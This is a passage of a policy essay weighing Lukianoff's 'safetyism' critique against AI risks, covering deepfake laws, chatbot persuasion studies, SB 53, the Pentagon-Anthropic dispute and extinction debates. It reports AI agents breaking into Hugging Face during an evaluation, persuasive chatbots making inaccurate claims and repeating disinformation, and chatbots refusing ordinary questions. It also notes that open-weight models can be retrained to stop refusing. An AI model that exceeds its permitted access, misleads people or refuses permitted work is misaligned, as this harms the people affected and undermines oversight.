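California appealed in September 2025. The following March, FIRE and TechFreedom (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae*, to uphold the decision in the parody makers' favour. Even if the court does, most deepfake rules may survive. California still requires campaigns to disclose AI in their own advertisements. In *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, Tiffany Hsu of the *New York Times* told her colleague Katie Glueck that 26 states had laws on political deepfakes by December 2025, and that most of those laws required some kind of disclosure. Mendez's reasoning is a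 problem for broad bans and for labels that spoil a joke, but he does not treat the fear of deepfakes as a panic.

### Were the warnings out of proportion?

In the Cato Institute briefing paper *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) writes that fears over AI "have reached the point of a moral panic". He thinks the greatest panic is about harmful speech, and cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 1,490 experts ranked AI-powered misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. He takes some fears seriously, and wants companies to stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons. Inserra quotes Lukianoff's testimony in support, but Lukianoff used "regulatory panic" to warn about what governments might do.

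The Forum set a deadline of early 2026 for its forecast but did not specify how much harm it expected, so nobody can cleanly refute the forecast. In *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"*, Mchangama and Kosseff (2026) argue that the predicted disaster did not occur in the 2024 elections.

The evidence from that year supports them. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no sign that AI had affected the European elections it studied, according to Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. It counted 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive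 ones cheaply without AI. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party had an AI version of the former dictator Suharto endorse its candidates. Voters would have known that he was dead.

A count of fakes misses those shared in private messages and does not measure how many voters changed their minds. It also reveals little about whether people trust genuine footage. A researcher told NPR of a "general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno had tested a related worry, that politicians would escape real scandals by calling the evidence fake. In five experiments with over 15,000 Americans, the tactic won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was common.

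Chatbots are more worrying than fake videos. For a 2025 paper in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. A model that combined every technique found to increase persuasion shifted people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 26 points if they had started out opposed. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and about 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive one were inaccurate.

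About two months before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump (*Nature*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for television-style advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

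These participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few voters do unprompted. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that most political questions to chatbots ask for facts, not advice on how to vote. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but said ordinary campaigning was still much easier to scale up. That may be changing. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in 2026 used AI to hold text conversations with voters and sometimes to persuade them.

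Covert campaigns could avoid the problem of consent. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that coordinate with each other, adapt to replies and create a false impression of public agreement. This is a forecast, and the cases so far are smaller. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Publication alone does not show that the stories persuaded readers.

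The 2026 midterms were the first big American test since these experiments. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most without a disclosure. The spending came to $137 million, and Republicans or their allies made over 80 per cent of the advertisements, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. In one, a fake James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, spoke to the camera for more than a minute. Daniel Dale of CNN quoted someone who found it "hyper-realistic" despite a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

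Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) drew the conclusion in the title of *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The result rules out the idea that such advertisements easily decide elections, but it cannot show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements.

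The warnings about deepfakes in 2024 were exaggerated, and the midterms gave little reason to revive them. There is much better evidence for the warnings about persuasive chatbots, but it all comes from experiments.

### Objections to the analogy

Lukianoff grants that printing caused "profound disruption" in the short term, and the *Los Angeles Times* article acknowledges a surge of misinformation but says that printing "also enabled the Enlightenment". But the Enlightenment began some two centuries after Gutenberg, and in the meantime printers sold manuals for finding witches. Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) studied 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679 and found that witch trials spread partly in response to nearby printings of the best-known manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*. Later gains in science did not help the people whom the courts burned, but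 censorship probably would not have saved them either. The *Malleus* was printed with a papal bull at the front, and the authorities who could have banned it were often the ones holding the trials. This is Mchangama's point about who gets to define falsehood, and it supports Lukianoff's position better than the appeal to the Enlightenment does.

A list of past panics is also a biased sample. People retell the scare over comic books because it now looks silly, and leave out the alarms that were right. In 1994 the Rwandan station RTLM broadcast calls to kill Tutsis. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of the participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. American officials considered jamming the station but decided against it. A defender of Lukianoff can correctly say that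 incitement to imminent violence is a crime even under American law, so nobody had to restrict radio as such. But that reply relies on examining the harm the broadcasts did, and AI has to be judged the same way rather than by the number of earlier false alarms.

Unlike the earlier media on Lukianoff's list, which he praised for making information easier to share, a chatbot composes what it tells people and answers their objections. In *AI & the First Amendment*, a set of slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) puts AI in a series that starts with the printing press, but says that AI "creates" expression. The difference matters because people ask chatbots whether a claim is true, which they never did with the telegraph, and the chatbot may repeat a lie. In Texas, the day after early voting began, a Russia-linked video falsely accused Talarico of misconduct, and AI tools from Google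 and Microsoft repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

The best reply is that chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is Strossen's counterspeech on a scale no human fact-checker could manage, and it is close to the better of the two futures that Lukianoff and McCord described. Whether chatbots correct people more than they mislead them will depend on what their operators want. Hackenburg's team found that training and prompting models to persuade tended to make them less accurate.

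Haidt, Lukianoff's co-author, is an awkward case for anyone who wants to dismiss fears of new media in general. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he proposes no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, and phone-free schools. Mchangama and Kosseff think his campaign is itself a moral panic, according to Techdirt's *Jonathan Haidt's Moral Panic Is As Old As Democracy Itself*. They cite a 2024 National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine review that found potential harms but did not conclude that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

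That criticism is theirs, not Lukianoff's, and Haidt praised *The War on Words* as a "must read". The two still differ in practice, because age limits like those Haidt wants usually require websites to check ages, and Lukianoff's organisation fights such laws in court. Both men start from antifragility, the idea that children grow stronger through challenges. Haidt argues that phones have replaced the unsupervised play that provides those challenges, so he thinks restricting a technology can restore them. Someone who accepts everything in *The Coddling of the American Mind* could therefore support or oppose limits on children's use of chatbots, depending on whether chatbots add to those challenges or replace them.

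## What the framing implies for AI safety advocacy

Lukianoff's most direct comment on AI safety is one sentence of his 2024 testimony to Congress, where he warned that a small number of Americans could end up deciding for everyone else which speech, ideas and questions to permit "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment.'" Researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Lukianoff was worried about a looser use of the word, in which an aligned chatbot is one that voices approved opinions. R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*, which supports the testimony, grants that everyone favours alignment in the abstract but says the trouble starts when regulators have to choose whose values count. Whether the warning applies to AI safety campaigners therefore depends on what they ask governments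 to do.

### The argument from concentration

Lukianoff's main argument against regulating AI is that few companies would survive it. This argument does not depend on whether users are fragile or resilient. He argues that a frightened public asks for rules, which the leading companies help to write. Those companies accept costs that smaller rivals cannot afford, so the rivals drop out or never start. The few remaining models come from people with similar educations and politics, and users mistake their shared bias for knowledge because they have nothing to check it against. Officials who want to censor then have only a handful of companies to pressure. Lukianoff called this a "government-empowered oligopoly" and thought it more likely than a government monopoly on advanced AI.

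He returned to the point that July, after Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, complained in the *New York Times* that the First Amendment was "out of control". Replying in *UnHerd* (2024), Lukianoff and his FIRE colleague Adam Goldstein argued that Wu was wrong to assume that keeping the government away from AI serves corporate America. Companies often want regulation, they wrote, as long as it comes on their own terms and is "hostile to their upstart competitors". They believed the leading AI companies were seeking such rules in Washington, and noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had said so too. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he also had a stake in the outcome.

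Events in California fit this prediction poorly. In 2024 technology companies "vehemently opposed" SB 1047, a bill on the liability of AI developers, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The companies then split over its milder successor, SB 53. Anthropic supported it early but said it would prefer a federal approach. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and meant that the public would not see risk assessments of models used only inside a company, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If companies were behind those changes, they wanted lighter rules for themselves rather than heavier ones for their rivals. The law also spares smaller companies some duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

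Lukianoff's worry is more plausible for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The AI Alliance, an open-source group that IBM and Meta founded, said the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would make it impossible for leading open-source developers to operate in the state. Under the bill, developers were expected to prevent misuse, but they cannot control a model once other people have copies. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign (Masnick, 2026). In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"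 (quoted in Reader Supported News, *Hegseth Wants to Make an Example Out of Anthropic*).

Anthropic would gain from limits on open models whether or not those models are dangerous, so its interest is a reason to check its claims but does not refute them. Companies can also gain from an absence of rules. The EFF opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws because overriding them would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". The single bias that Lukianoff expected the process to end in had not appeared by 2025, when eight companies' models still differed widely in which political prompts they accepted.

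### "Skynet or Big Brother"

Lukianoff told Congress that decentralised development gives people a better chance against foreign rivals "or even Skynet or Big Brother". The mention of Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, is the closest the testimony comes to discussing extinction. Lukianoff did not explain how decentralisation would help.

A Big Brother government that wants to control what people learn has a harder job if there are hundreds of independent models, especially if some run on people's own computers. FIRE's grants for open-source AI follow from the same idea.

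The Skynet scenario is a harder case for Lukianoff. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control and does irreversible damage. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 5 per cent with five developers and about 40 per cent with fifty. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that nobody else's system can contain the damage. A defender of Lukianoff would dispute the second assumption, since having many developers also means having many defenders, and a flaw in one company's system might not exist in another's. That reply could be right for hacking, where defenders can patch the holes that attackers find. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, because designing one could take much less time than vaccinating a population.

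Decentralisation protects people against a censor, but it protects them against a catastrophe only if defence keeps up with attack. Safety campaigners who want to restrict open-weight models disagree with Lukianoff about this, and rewording their case will not change that. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and its developer cannot take it back.

### Who is being protected?

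Much of the confusion about safetyism and AI comes from using "safety" for two aims. Content safety limits what an AI system says because of its effect on the reader or on public debate. Catastrophic-risk safety tries to prevent mass harm, whether from people misusing AI or from AI systems acting outside human control. Accusing someone of safetyism means saying both that they underestimate the people they are protecting and that they have stopped weighing safety against anything else. The first criticism makes sense only when the aim is to protect a reader.

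A chatbot that refuses to answer a question about which speakers a college should allow on campus is fully open to the charge of safetyism. The user is an adult, the feared harm is an opinion, and the refusal leaves the user without an answer. Campaigners against catastrophic risk don't need to defend refusals like this one, and they lose credibility if people think they are defending them.

A developer whose model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily is worried about the people the user might infect, not about the user's resilience. *The Coddling of the American Mind* does not discuss those people. Free speech principles still apply, and FIRE holds that liability "properly falls on the perpetrator of those acts", not on the tools the perpetrator used. That works for fraud, because a court can compensate the victim and deter the next fraudster, but it works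 badly for a pandemic, which no court can undo and which may be started by someone who does not fear prison. Lukianoff's allies mostly accept this, as Inserra's exception for bioweapons shows.

The second part of the charge can still apply, because a developer can make its model refuse too much. If a model won't give a virology student an answer that is in standard textbooks, the student loses something and nobody is safer. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk accounts for this by excluding information from a model if people can already find much the same information elsewhere.

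Developers use similar methods to train a model to refuse a weapons request and a political one, which complicates the distinction between the two. A company or government that has built the tools for the first can use them for the second. Campaigners can answer this fear by asking for narrow rules that name the weapons concerned and by opposing broad rules against "harmful" output.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

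In 2026 Lukianoff had to apply his principles to a company known for its safety rules. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using the chatbot Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. A federal judge, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction in March.

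Lukianoff signed a letter about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, and wrote an essay calling for a "separation of power and truth". FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which EFF and the Cato Institute joined, quotes the essay's description of Claude as a "system that talks, explains, summarizes, argues, and refuses". FIRE argued that Claude's safeguards express the values of the people who built it, so forcing Anthropic to remove them would be compelled speech. This argument is consistent with Lukianoff's complaints about ChatGPT's refusals, because he thinks companies are free to refuse even when refusing is foolish.

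FIRE's theory helps safety campaigners by protecting a cautious company from a government that wants safeguards removed, but it would also help a careless company resist a government that wants them added. FIRE says officials cannot force AI models to run without safeguards, just as they cannot force newspapers "to print or censor articles on specified topics". It thinks strict scrutiny applies to such demands even when national security is at stake. Under that test, a government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it has to. A law requiring models to withhold instructions for a nerve agent might survive the test, but the state would have to prove that the danger was real.

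FIRE and its partners also agreed with Anthropic that AI-driven mass surveillance poses "serious, novel risks" and that the law has not caught up. Early in 2025, FIRE had told legislators that existing laws address the vast majority of the harms they were worried about. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about private people using AI and the later one was about the state. The later statement shows that FIRE accepts warnings about new dangers from AI, at least when the danger comes from a government.

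### Laws on frontier AI

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describes four main duties. All developers of these models must post a report before releasing a new one and must report critical safety incidents. Those above a revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

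None of this regulates what a chatbot says. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as "structured transparency", meant to gather evidence before the state regulates further. Critics had objected that there was too little evidence to justify regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A reporting law is a reasonable answer to that objection, and it is hard to call safetyism, because the state is collecting the information it would need to weigh the risk.

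Laws that make companies publish reports still face a free speech objection, because they compel speech. Neither Lukianoff nor FIRE seems to have taken a public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act, the federal attempts to override state AI laws, or extinction risk itself. The closest is an early 2025 statement on a Texas bill about algorithmic discrimination, in which FIRE said that compulsory risk reports "will raise First Amendment concerns" when they cover a model's expressive output. FIRE pointed to a 2024 ruling that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they moderate content such as hate speech. That precedent is weaker for a report on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is less political, but a company could still make the argument.

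Other groups have been more outspoken. NetChoice, a technology trade association, said the RAISE Act "compels speech" and urged New York's governor to veto it. TechFreedom, FIRE's partner in the California deepfake case, signed a letter against the bill, but FIRE is not among the signatories in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. New York finished its law in March 2026. The law is now closer to California's but gives companies 72 hours to disclose an incident rather than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

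Free speech groups do not all support federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Opposes Government's Proposal to Preempt State AI Regulations* called sweeping versions "a shortsighted mistake". President Trump issued an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws anyway. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Commerce Department had still not published the list of such laws that the order required by June 2026, which left the Federal Communications Commission waiting too.

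### Agents that act

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR. The break-in had nothing to do with shielding readers from ideas, so the first part of the safetyism charge does not apply. Free speech law is also little help to a developer here. American courts have treated source code as speech since the encryption cases of the 1990s, but that has never made it legal to run a program that breaks into someone's computer. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government choose what AI may say, but that argument is about output that people read. At a briefing for Congress in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both the view that everything an AI system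 does is speech and the view that none of it is (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

Antifragility can be an argument for incident reporting. An industry could grow stronger by learning from small failures, but only if companies report them. A late amendment to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, so a company may not have to report a near miss. Someone who took *Coddling* seriously could reasonably want that amendment reversed.

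Taleb himself has identified a limit to the analogy. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, he and his colleagues argued that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning fails when a harm could be total and irreversible, because nothing survives to learn from it. Their example was genetically modified crops, and many scientists think they were wrong about that risk. But the principle still matters for Lukianoff's account of knowledge, in which people make mistakes and others correct them, because that account justifies tolerating a great many errors only as long as someone is left to correct them.

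### Safetyism and the fear of extinction

Other writers have applied the language of safetyism and panic directly to warnings about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley did so in a 2024 primer on the "AI technopanic", their word for a moral panic about a technology. *Against Safetyism*, a 2023 RealClearBooks essay, dismisses scenarios such as the "paperclip maximizer" as science fiction. In that thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The essay objects that such stories assume developers cannot build in safety measures, nobody can contain AI, and a superintelligent system will "invariably turn evil".

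The last objection misses the point of the story, in which the system does harm by pursuing a harmless goal too well, not because it is evil. The objection about containment was fair in 2023, when the scenarios were hypothetical. It is weaker after the Hugging Face intrusion, although breaking into a company is far short of ending humanity.

The language grew harsher in September 2026. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* (2026) attacked Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had warned on television that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026), a free speech lawyer, responded to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called for a bipartisan effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Byrne thinks Yudkowsky's programme would need "draconian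 government control over speech and publication", and says there is no evidence for the disaster it is meant to prevent. Nobody can have direct evidence of an extinction in advance, but there is some evidence about the steps that would lead to one, such as whether AI systems evade controls.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares anticipated the charge of alarmism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that people in authority have often played down catastrophic risks, as with the *Titanic* and Chernobyl, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. This has the same flaw as the lists of past panics. People remember the ship that sank after experts called it safe and forget the thousands that experts rightly called safe. Neither list shows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The safety researcher David Krueger makes a better reply in Merion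 West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, where his interviewer raises the First Amendment and the danger of handing power to well-connected companies. Krueger denies that superintelligence would be just another technological upheaval. If he is right, the record of earlier technologies is weak evidence both for and against alarm about AI.

Some campaigners write in a way that invites the charge of safetyism. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and says all other efforts are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". A priority that overrides everything else sounds like Lukianoff and Haidt's "sacred value". But their definition covers people who refuse trade-offs however unlikely the danger, and the essay says extinction could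 be more likely than not. At those odds, someone weighing the risks would also put preventing extinction first. The essay also says that lesser measures would not bring the risk down to "an acceptable level", which implies that some level would be acceptable. A critic should argue that the odds are much lower, which the charge of safetyism does not do.

The best-known call for a ban is conditional too. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announced a statement whose signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. They do not ask for limits on what chatbots say. Such a ban is harder to write into law. Senator Bernie Sanders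 has sponsored one, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If that is accurate, the bill would take away tools people already use, although its target is superintelligence. Campaigners need a better definition of what the ban covers to answer this objection, which does not depend on the idea of safetyism.

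American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) shares the right's contempt for what it calls "Biden-era safetyism", but makes a conservative case for regulating AI. It argues that warnings of extinction remind voters of climate activism and the pandemic, and that the public rarely acts on "obscure, abstract threats". It doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction, but sets it aside for now to focus on harms that people can already see, such as students who stop thinking for themselves and teenagers who depend on artificial companions. Citing Haidt's work on smartphones, it proposes that minors need a parent's consent or a teacher's supervision to use chatbots.

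This may be sound advice on how to win votes, but it is an odd way to avoid safetyism, because it starts with the emotional effects of conversation on young people and postpones the danger that has nothing to do with anyone's feelings. It would also require the kind of age checks that FIRE opposes.
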